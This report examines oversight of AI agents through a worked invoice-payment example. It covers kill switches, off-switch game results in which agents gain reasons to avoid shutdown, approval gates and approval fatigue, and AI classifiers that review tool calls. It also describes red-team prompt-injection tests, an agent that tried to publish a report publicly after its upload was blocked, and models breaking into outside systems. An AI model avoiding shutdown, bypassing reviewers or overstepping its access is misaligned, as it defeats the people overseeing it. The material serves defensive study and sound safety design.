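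Restarting a paused agent can make it repeat an action. If the pause came after the bank accepted a payment but before the agent recorded it, the agent may pay again when it resumes. Giving each payment a unique number prevents this, because the bank can refuse a number it has already received. *MI9* adds that a contained agent needs feedback it can interpret. Otherwise, it may keep repeating a blocked action or planning around a failure that does not exist. The framework also aims to preserve the agent's plan and legitimate work during containment, and to avoid causing failures in other agents that depend on it.

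Stopping some agents is unsafe. If an agent that controls the cooling in a food warehouse stops, the food will spoil. Its kill switch has to transfer control to something simpler, such as a thermostat with a fixed setting.

People may also rely on the service the agent provides. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, warned that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommended that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. If the invoice agent normally handles 400 invoices a day and clerks can handle 120 without it, an investigation lasting three weeks (15 working days) would leave 4,200 invoices unsettled. Staff facing that backlog might well restart the agent too early.

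Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised companies to build a decision tree before an incident that covers what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. For the invoice company, one branch could return the agent to suggesting payments, with clerks releasing them. This would keep much of the agent's benefit while removing its ability to send money, but it only works if the clerks can still judge invoices themselves.

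### The off-switch game

An outside switch stops an agent whether or not the agent cooperates. Researchers have also studied when an agent would have its own reason not to interfere with the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but which is unsure what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

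Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being good.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

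Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot can be switched off by a perfectly rational person, deferring to that person is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot is unsure whether its action is good. The off switch is valuable to the robot because the person knows something it does not.

Now suppose the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.9, and the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time.

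- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8. The person allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time.

The robot now prefers to act without asking, although its aims are the same as before. With these payoffs, it will defer only if the person's error rate is below 2/11, or about 18%. The margin is small, but overconfidence is more worrying. If the action is really good with probability 0.6, acting is worth −2, while deferring even to this fallible person is worth 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2. An overconfident robot would skip this check because it overestimates the chance that the action is good, even though its mistake makes the check more necessary.

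Later work weakened the result further. Carey (2018) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot of this kind can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if programmers misdescribe the possible goals. Carey argued for systems whose obedience depends on much less, such as one verified module. An external kill switch comes close to this. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024), the robot and the person see different things, and the robot sometimes does better by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals. An invoice agent might be in this position if it had read a delivery record that the clerk could not open.

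The game is a simplified model, and nobody builds commercial agents by writing down such probabilities. Still, it shows that an agent's willingness to wait depends on how confident it is and how reliable it thinks people are. A company can't control either very well. If the surrounding software holds every payment until a clerk releases it, the agent can't act at once.

### Learning from interruptions

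Another problem is that an agent that learns from experience can learn from being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, and carrying them in is more valuable. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though nobody intended to teach it that.

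Suppose a robot earns 10 for carrying outside and 6 for sorting inside, but a person interrupts half of its trips outside, which then earn nothing. If the robot learns by Sarsa, a standard method, it values a trip by what it actually does next. The trips average 5, less than sorting earns, so it stays inside. If it learns by Q-learning, another standard method, it values a trip by the best action available next, which is still carrying. The value stays at 10, so it goes out. Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as though the interruptions would not happen. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and showed how to modify Sarsa so that it does too.

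In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) found that groups of agents are harder to interrupt safely than single agents, because each agent can learn from the others' interruptions as well as its own. For agents that learn independently, they proposed discarding whatever the agents observed while any of them was interrupted.

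These proofs concern agents that learn by trial and error. They do not cover an agent that reasons about the switch in advance, and most commercial agents don't update their models during a task. But the problem can return when a developer trains the next model on records of past tasks. If the training treats an interrupted task as a failure, it may reward whatever behaviour avoided interruption. Developers could easily leave interrupted tasks out of the score as a precaution, but it is unclear how well this would work for models trained this way.

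### The American guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which advises organisations to design security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI, as Johnson notes, so the document covers today's agents.

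The document sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers. The agencies want these organisations to decide in advance how to respond to each type of event, enforce those responses automatically, and build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent. They say organisations should run drills, secure their monitors, and look for anything that could outlast a shutdown, including copies of the model and unmonitored ways to run it. Before letting an agent resume, organisations should verify and strengthen containment.

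Johnson reports that, under the guidance, executives should also become more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks. This makes sense for restarts, but for pauses, automatic enforcement has to come first. If a pause had to wait half an hour for an executive, an agent making 20 tool calls a minute would make 600 more.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. They also define near-misses, which many companies would otherwise leave unrecorded. The definition of a control incident addresses a complaint from Anthropic and Microsoft, which both told NIST that existing definitions of an incident did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

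The new definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, because the agencies count the attacker's hidden text as an instruction. If an invoice agent paid a fraudster because of an invoice's small print, that would therefore be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction may help with statistics, but the engineer who has to stop the agent will not know which kind of incident it is. The NSA's press release (2026) adds some confusion by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", although under the guidance itself an incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

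Townsend (2026) used the phrase "rogue AI agents" in October when covering the document in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. Parnes (2026) used it again on 3 December in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and complained that NIST's playbook, almost certainly the October guidance, leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

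The complaint is partly fair. The guidance recommends a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, and its eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties. But its main readers are the organisations that run the agents, and it is voluntary, so a company whose systems an agent has entered cannot use it to demand anything. It is also unsettled who should contact the victim when one firm made the model and another ran it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need to be clarified.

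A reporting channel also helps only victims who know that something has happened. The two organisations that Anthropic reached after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the break-ins.

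## Human oversight and approval

Human approval is meant to prevent damage by having a person decide before the agent acts, whereas a kill switch stops damage that has already begun. Almost every list of principles for agents includes some form of approval, but there is strong evidence that the simplest form, in which a person approves every action, works badly.

### Ways to involve a person

Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve an agent's action before it happens, and "on the loop" when the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. A company also has to choose what the person looks at and when.

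The strictest option is to require a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. The invoice agent makes 4,800 tool calls a day, which is too many for any clerk to approve. The company could exempt lookups and ask the clerk to approve only calls that change or send something, but that may still leave her hundreds of decisions a day.

The clerk can approve a plan instead. The agent proposes to match the valve invoice, merge two duplicate supplier records and draft a payment of €8,400, and she accepts or rejects all of it at once. She makes fewer decisions and can see how the steps fit together. But the agent writes the plan before it has read everything, and a hidden instruction in a later document could change what it does, so the surrounding software has to block any step that is not in the plan.

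With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person monitors it. OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator, had a "watch mode" that required users to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. Monitoring suits slow work, because a person watching an agent that makes 20 tool calls a minute has only three seconds to understand each one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents can outpace human monitoring.

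In batch review, a person looks at many actions together. A clerk who releases the day's payments at 17:00 can compare them and notice that three suppliers have changed banks in the same week. Some companies review batches only after the actions have taken effect. At Dayos, the software company in IMDA's case study, a reviewer checks a cross-section of automatically resolved IT requests every two weeks. Access granted by mistake could therefore remain in place for up to two weeks, or much longer if the request is not in the sample.

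Finally, a second AI model can review each proposed action and either let it through, block it or refer it to a person.

A company can combine these modes. IMDA describes how Bank of Singapore, a private bank, uses agents to draft memos on the sources of its customers' wealth. The agents extract figures, write the drafts and check them. People review the work at critical points, including after the agents have assessed a customer's income documents, and give final approval. Reviewers can then catch an error in the income figures before the rest of the memo relies on it.

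### One payment at an approval gate

An approval gate is software that holds a tool call until a person decides what to do with it. Suppose an email says that a supplier has changed banks, an employee updates the supplier's record, and nine days later the agent tries to pay €8,400 to the new account. The gate would hold that payment until a person reviewed it.

1. The agent produces the tool call. A policy service outside the model checks it against the company's rules, finds that the account is new, and holds the call. The agent moves on to other invoices.
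2. The clerk receives a request. It shows the amount, the old and new accounts, the email behind the change, the rule that triggered the gate and whether the company could get the money back. Ordinary software, not the agent, fills in these fields.
3. She can approve the payment, reject it or edit it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers the same three choices. She can also leave the request open while she phones the supplier, using the number in the original contract.
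4. If nobody answers by the end of the next day, the request lapses and no money moves.
5. If she approves, the software carries out exactly the call she saw. It stores a hash of the call with her approval and refuses any call that does not match, so the agent cannot change the account afterwards.
6. The audit log records what she saw, what she chose, her reason and how long she took. If she decides most requests within two seconds, the company has learned that her approval means little.

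IMDA advises companies to enforce approval through the system where possible, rather than through instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". It also recommends testing the controls before deployment by attempting actions they should block. A paper co-written by the Australian Signals Directorate recommends continuing such tests after deployment, with regular checks of whether an agent can get around human approval.

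### What should trigger the gate

For the invoice agent, the four triggers for human approval in IMDA's framework could work like this:

- High stakes: the agent wants to make a payment above €5,000 or change a contract.
- Irreversible actions: it wants to email price information to someone outside the company.
- Behaviour out of the ordinary: it starts its tenth edit of a supplier record in an hour, when it normally makes two.
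- Limits set by the user: the clerk has asked to see anything that involves a supplier in a dispute.

These triggers can produce too many approval requests. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, so a company that applied the framework literally would ask the clerk to approve each of the 400 payments made every day. If the company held small payments until the evening, she could review them as a batch.

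Triggers can also miss harm that builds up through small actions. Forty payments of €200 to the same fraudster add up to €8,000, but none reaches a €5,000 limit. The rule should therefore also cover the total paid to each account over, say, a month.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. An agent that mistakes a fraudulent payment for a routine one will probably also conclude that nobody needs to check it. Their examples of actions that need a person's approval include system resets, outgoing network connections and deletion of critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, so that people can focus on the most serious decisions. They also want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain.

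### Whether reviewers notice

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. A clerk may approve a wrong payment because the software proposed it, or overlook one because the software raised no alert. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, along with research on how people use such systems. The research showed that training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

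Reviewers also often lack time. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports this point from Ben Green, the University of Michigan professor who wrote the survey, about people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection. They have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging the decisions.

People scrutinize an AI agent's actions less when they are asked to approve too many, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

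A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because most commands are harmless. To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

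Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting a real project might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these prompts with an AI reviewer. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because they were the same throughout. Some of that decline could still come from differences between testers, if those who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

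People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of permission requests. This is weak evidence for plan approval, since users may reject a sensible plan because they prefer another method. It does not show that they would spot a dangerous step.

Many people also avoid approval prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A strict approval rule can therefore lead to less supervision than a moderate one if people find it annoying enough to turn off. Sandboxing is a better way to reduce prompts because its limits stay in place.

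### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is one of the largest studies of how people supervise agents. It draws on 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and on samples of Claude Code use, including 500,000 interactive sessions.

Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

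Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. The figures fit this conclusion, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The study did not measure whether interruptions prevented harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done so.

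People also struggle to keep watching an agent that works for a long time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone who sits through 45 minutes of routine steps may not be paying attention when the agent makes a mistake.

Agents can also stop to consult the user. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to seek approval before an action in 11%. These questions are useful when a request is vague, but they offer little protection when an agent is confident and wrong or when an attacker has hijacked it.

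Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Some human involvement was found in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where the work was hardest to predict. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because it used Claude to classify the calls, and Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If the same share of the invoice agent's actions were irreversible, requiring approval for them would pause about 3 of every 400 actions. The agent's actual share would be higher, because almost half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. Programmers can also test an agent's work by running it, so the study's findings may not apply to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

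Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action. It says that requiring approval each time would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit from this approach. The experiment with the testers supports its case against approving everything, but there is much less evidence that monitoring by experienced users works better.

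### Reviewing 20 payments instead of 400

Suppose the invoice agent drafts 400 payments a day, and two of them are harmful because of fraud or a serious error. A clerk who reviews all 400 catches 30% of the harmful payments, or 0.6 a day on average. At 20 seconds each, the reviews take her 133 minutes.

Now suppose software selects 20 payments for her to review, including 90% of the harmful ones. Because she has so few to check, she catches 90% of the harmful payments she sees. On average she finds 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 a day, and the work takes about 7 minutes.

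Most of the improvement in detection comes from assuming that the clerk looks more carefully. If she still caught only 30%, she would find 0.54 harmful payments a day, slightly fewer than before, though in a twentieth of the time. The assumption needs testing, since even early in their sessions Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. The clerk may do better because about one in 11 of the selected payments is harmful, compared with one in 200 before, which gives her more reason to stay alert. She could also spend two minutes on each and still finish in 40 minutes.

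The result also depends heavily on what share of the harmful payments the software selects. In the table, her catch rate stays at 90% and only that share changes.

| Share of harmful payments in the selected 20 | Harmful payments found per day |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.62 |
| 60% | 1.08 |
| One third | 0.60 |
| 5%, as in a random selection | 0.09 |

If the software selects fewer than a third of the harmful payments, the clerk would find more by reviewing all 400 badly. A fraudster can cause this, for example by sending invoices for €4,900 if the software selects payments above €5,000.

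The company cannot easily tell how good its selection is, because nobody looks at the other 380 payments. The clerk could review 20 of those at random each day, which would take another 7 minutes. If the software really selects 90% of the harmful payments, she will find a harmful one in the random sample about once every 106 working days. If it selects only a third, she will find one about every 16 working days. After three months, the company would have a fair idea which is closer to the truth. The random sample would catch very little fraud, but without it the company might rely on a bad rule for years.

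### Who takes the blame

Suppose a clerk who has to review 400 payments a day approves a fraudulent one. The company's record of her approval makes her look responsible, although she had 20 seconds to find the problem and no say in her workload.

Green argues that many oversight rules assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the research does not support. The rules then create a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. When the system fails, its vendor and the agency that chose it can avoid accountability by blaming the person who was supposed to oversee it. In one of Green's examples, from Detroit, the blame for a wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match shifted to the officers who had used the software.

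Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard for government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if its case won approval.

A private company has no equivalent of the public vote, but it could follow the first part by showing, before it uses the invoice agent, that its clerks catch harmful payments at the workload it plans to give them. Green's criticism applies to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act if companies satisfy it with a stop button and a named overseer but never measure what the overseer catches.

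The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend clearly assigning responsibility for an agent's errors. This could protect the clerk who approves 400 payments a day or make her position worse, depending on whom the company names. If it names the manager who assigned all 400 approvals to one person, the person responsible will be able to change that workload.

### Replies to the criticism

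One reply to Green's objection is to have people make fewer, better-chosen decisions. A clerk who reviews 20 requests a day, with the original email in front of her and time to phone the supplier, has much more control than one who reviews 400. This answers much of the objection, but only if the company also checks what the other 380 payments contain.

A company can also train its reviewers. The planted errors that test a clerk during staged deployment can give her practice too, if the company tells her straight away when she misses one. Given the research Green surveyed, though, a company should expect training to only reduce automation bias. IMDA also calls for regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

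A company can also give an agent more autonomy once it has a good record, and drop the approvals that are no longer needed. But this can make the remaining approvals harder. If harmful payments fall from two a day to two a month, the clerk may go weeks without seeing one and get out of practice. Planted errors therefore become more useful as the agent improves.

Green and Anthropic both think that requiring a person to approve a machine's decisions can fail to make anyone safer. But Anthropic wants regulators to avoid prescribing particular forms of oversight for now, while Green wants organisations to prove that their oversight of a system works before they use it, and not to use it if they can't.

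### AI reviewers

The last option is to have AI do most of the reviewing. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. According to Anthropic, a classifier, which is an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checks each tool call and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When a call is blocked, the agent tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually.

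In one case inside the company, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. A tired user might well have approved it, since the agent was only trying to finish the job.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that people had approved, while people rejected only 6 that it had let through. If a person had also reviewed every command, and either the person or the classifier could block it, the catch rate would have risen only to 89.6%.

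The same figures show that the classifier and the human testers tend to miss the same commands. The classifier missed 116. If its mistakes were unrelated to the testers' mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of those, at their usual rate of 13.6%, but they caught 6.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

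### Who checks the AI reviewer

Much of this evidence comes from the company that makes both the agent and its reviewer. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) cites earlier figures from Anthropic, in which auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. With the same error rates, a reviewer of the 400 daily payments would block about 1.6 harmless payments a day and miss a harmful one roughly every three days, but nobody has shown that rates measured on coding carry over to payments.

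An average rate can also hide poor performance in particular kinds of cases. Ji and colleagues carried out the first independent evaluation of auto mode, focusing on cases where they deliberately left it unclear what the user had authorised. Such cases are common at work. For example, a clerk who asks an agent to "tidy up the supplier list" may or may not want it to delete any suppliers.

Outside testers can make it harder for a developer to tune its reviewer to the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and kept another set secret. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

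Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injections ten times each on several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attempts even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode's AI reviewer had almost nothing left to catch. The test gives better evidence for AI review in OpenAI's product, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and about 6% of the time with the automatic reviewer.

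An AI reviewer, such as a guardian agent, can miss the same problems as the agent it checks. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) also warns that agents can reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. A company can reduce both risks by using a different model as the reviewer and showing it the tool call and the user's request, but not the agent's explanation.

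Some decisions need no AI judgement. Auto mode has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or passwords outside the company. The classifier should never approve these actions, so users who want one have to leave auto mode or do it themselves. The invoice company could similarly forbid payments to any account less than two days old, whatever the reviewer concludes.

People then have to check the reviewer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend prioritizing incidents in which a safeguard has triggered or a person has refused an action. This would reveal attacks and false alarms but not the harmful actions that the reviewer let through. To measure how often it misses them, the company could run 100 known harmful payments through the reviewer every month in a test environment, which takes hardly any of the clerk's time. If the reviewer normally misses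 11 and misses 25 after an update, the company should go back to the old version. It also needs to add new kinds of fraud to the test, since a reviewer that does well on old examples can still miss new ones.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reviewers will do this better if they have not already clicked through 50 routine prompts that day.

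## Costs, conflicts and actual use

Every safeguard for an agent costs money, takes staff time or slows the work, and some safeguards conflict with each other. Lists of measures often include no guidance on which to prioritize in a conflict, so a company that tries to adopt a whole list has to decide for itself.

### Where the measures conflict

An investigator wants the invoice agent's audit log to hold everything the agent read, but data protection law limits a company to keeping the personal data it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors ask for comprehensive logs covering prompts, memory and internal reasoning. The only limit they suggest is storage-efficient logging, which reduces volume but does little for privacy. A company can partly satisfy both demands with two retention periods. It might keep tool calls for several years but delete the full text of emails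 after 90 days, which would make a fraud discovered on day 100 harder to explain.

Monitoring an agent conflicts with least privilege, because a monitor that checks the agent's payments against its instructions and past behaviour has to see all of them. The agent may have access to one supplier at a time while the monitor has access to all 200, which would make the monitor the better target for an attacker. The agencies want both minimal privileges and monitoring of all operations, but they don't specify how much access a monitor should have. One answer is to give the monitor broad read access but no outside connection and no power except to pause the agent. An attacker who controlled it could then halt payments or hide a theft, but could not send money or leak prices.

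Under the same heading, the agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and that agents keep working in part when some functions fail. A company can follow both recommendations by deciding for each function whether the agent should stop. If the supplier database looks wrong, for example, the agent stops paying bills but keeps sorting the mailbox. This doesn't help when a function is both dangerous and urgent, such as a payment that keeps a factory's electricity on. The agencies' general preference for containment suggests that the agent should stop there too, which is reasonable only if a person is available to make the payment.

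Waiting for human approval is a problem for agents that defend computer networks. If an intruder is copying 50 files a second at three in the morning and the agent has to wait ten minutes for approval, the intruder gets 30,000 more files. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions such as system resets, but they accept automatic action when it reduces a misbehaving agent's access. A company could apply the same reasoning to defence by letting the agent disconnect a machine for 15 minutes without approval and having a person decide whether to wipe it or reconnect it. Some machines, such as the payment server on payday, should be exempt from automatic disconnection because a mistake would do too much damage.

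Security fixes can conflict with staged deployment. The agencies recommend both phased rollout and rapid patches for problems that appear in the logs, without saying which takes priority. A patch to an email filter changes little else, so the company can install it within an hour. A new model that resists a particular attack has to go through testing again. If that takes ten working days and fraudsters exploit the old flaw twice a day, waiting exposes the company to 20 more attacks. The company can instead install the new model at once and move the agent back to drafting payments for a clerk to release. This fixes the flaw without letting an untested agent release payments, but clerks have to spend time releasing them for those ten days.

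### Three set-ups for the invoice agent

The cost of safeguards depends heavily on how strict they are. Suppose the company receives 400 invoices a day, two of which would lead to a harmful payment if nobody intervened. Settling an invoice by hand takes four minutes, and staff time costs €30 an hour. The agent costs €50 a day to run. Delaying a payment by a day costs €0.25 in lost discounts and reminders, and a harmful payment that is not stopped costs €500 on average. These figures are all assumptions.

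In the light set-up, the agent has permanent access to every supplier's record and pays every bill itself. Staff spend half an hour a day on upkeep.

In the medium set-up, the agent gets access for one task at a time. Twenty invoices a day need extra access, and a clerk takes three minutes to grant each request. The clerk also spends two minutes checking each of 20 payments that software selects. As before, the software selects 90% of harmful payments and the clerk catches 90% of those. Upkeep takes an hour.

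Under the strict set-up, the clerk also spends one minute reviewing each of the other 380 payments and catches 30% of the harmful ones among them. Tighter access rules raise the number of exceptions to 60, upkeep takes two hours, and every payment waits until the next day.

| Per day | By hand | Light | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time (minutes) | 1,600 | 30 | 160 | 720 |
| Staff cost | €800 | €15 | €80 | €360 |
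| Cost of delays | €100 | €0 | €10 | €100 |
| Running the agent | €0 | €50 | €50 | €50 |
| Harmful payments that get through | 0.5 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Expected loss from them | €250 | €1,000 | €190 | €160 |
| Total | €1,150 | €1,065 | €330 | €670 |
| Suppliers exposed if an attacker hijacks one task | none | 200 | 1 | 1 |

The medium set-up is by far the cheapest. The light one saves only €85 a day compared with working by hand, because fraud and errors cancel out nearly all the savings on staff. That adds up to €21,250 over 250 working days, and a single leak of all 200 suppliers' prices could easily cost more.

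Moving from medium to strict costs another €370 a day before losses and stops 0.06 more harmful payments a day, or about one every 17 working days. That is roughly €6,200 for each payment stopped, which makes sense if harmful payments average tens of thousands of euros, but not if they average €500.

The agent stops being worth using when checking its work takes about as long as doing the work. Suppose the clerk in the strict set-up opens the order and delivery record for each of the 380 payments and spends four minutes per payment instead of one. Staff time rises to 1,860 minutes, more than the company would need with no agent. Even if she now catches 75% of the harmful payments in that group, the total cost is €1,195 a day, compared with €1,150 by hand.

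Small companies reach that point sooner because some costs do not shrink with the workload. If the medium set-up costs €60,000 to build, a company with 400 invoices a day recovers the money in 73 working days. A company with 20 invoices a day and the same hour of upkeep would save €12.50 a day and need about 19 years to recover it.

### Resilience first, and simpler alternatives

The six-agency guidance advises putting resilience before efficiency. Taken literally, this favours the strict set-up over the medium one almost regardless of cost, because the strict one lets slightly fewer harmful payments through. A more practical approach is to set limits on harm and choose the cheapest set-up that stays within them. If the company will accept one harmful payment every two days and one exposed supplier, the medium and strict set-ups both qualify, and it can choose the medium one. The agencies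 don't propose such limits, so each organisation has to set its own.

Efficiency is usually the reason for using an agent, so putting it last will sometimes mean not using one. The agencies seem to accept this. They advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these may carry less risk.

The agencies consider agents suitable for repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks, but ordinary software already does those well. If 340 of the 400 invoices match an order and a delivery record exactly, a fixed program can approve them. Because it only compares numbers, an instruction hidden in the small print has no effect on it. Clerks can settle the other 60 invoices by hand for €120 a day. An agent that did this work and needed an hour of upkeep a day would save at most €90 a day, so it would take nearly three years to recover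 €60,000. The company might save more by asking suppliers that bill every day to send one invoice a month.

An agent's advantage over a fixed program is that it can handle the 60 messy invoices. These are also the invoices most likely to involve a mistake or fraud, so handling them is hardly low-risk.

### What developers build

Developers at IBM face the same choice. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 of them, each from a different product team, about agents for uses such as customer support and IT. Each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, consequences and the team's safeguards. The table shows how many described each of the main types.

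| Safeguard | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Fixed steps, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Checks on the agent's actions and results | 14 |
| General software practice, such as backups, monitoring and code review | 14 |
| Traces, notices or sources that users can see | 13 |
| Filtering of data going in or out | 11 |
| Access control for data and tools | 9 |
| Narrowly defined, limited or reversible tools | 8 |
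| Human approval or revision of actions | 7 |
| Easier or narrower goals | 5 |
| Time limits on actions | 3 |

The table shows which safeguards developers tend to use, but it doesn't measure adoption rates. A developer who chose to discuss wrong answers had little reason to mention access control, even if the product had it. The most common safeguard was making the agent less flexible. One developer had turned an agent into a "predefined workflow", which is close to the fixed program that could handle most of the invoices.

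Developers gave several reasons for doing less to reduce risks. Twenty-two mentioned engineering costs, which continue after release because safeguards need maintenance. Twelve described a loss of performance, and one said "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Ten said risk work competed with business priorities, nine mentioned time pressure, and six mentioned the cost of extra computation.

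Seventeen developers also worried that their safeguards were inconsistent. Many of these safeguards use a language model to check the agent, so they can fail in the same unpredictable ways. One developer called such a check "another point of failure".

Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents, at a company with an AI ethics board and its own governance software. Developers elsewhere may well do less about these risks.

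Other studies also find that companies rely on limits around the agent. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rated 12 companies' use of agents in production on a scale from 0 to 5, placing seven at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents had bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and people or tests checked the output before anyone relied on it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that teams get reliability from the design of the whole system more than from better algorithms.

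### What users do with the controls

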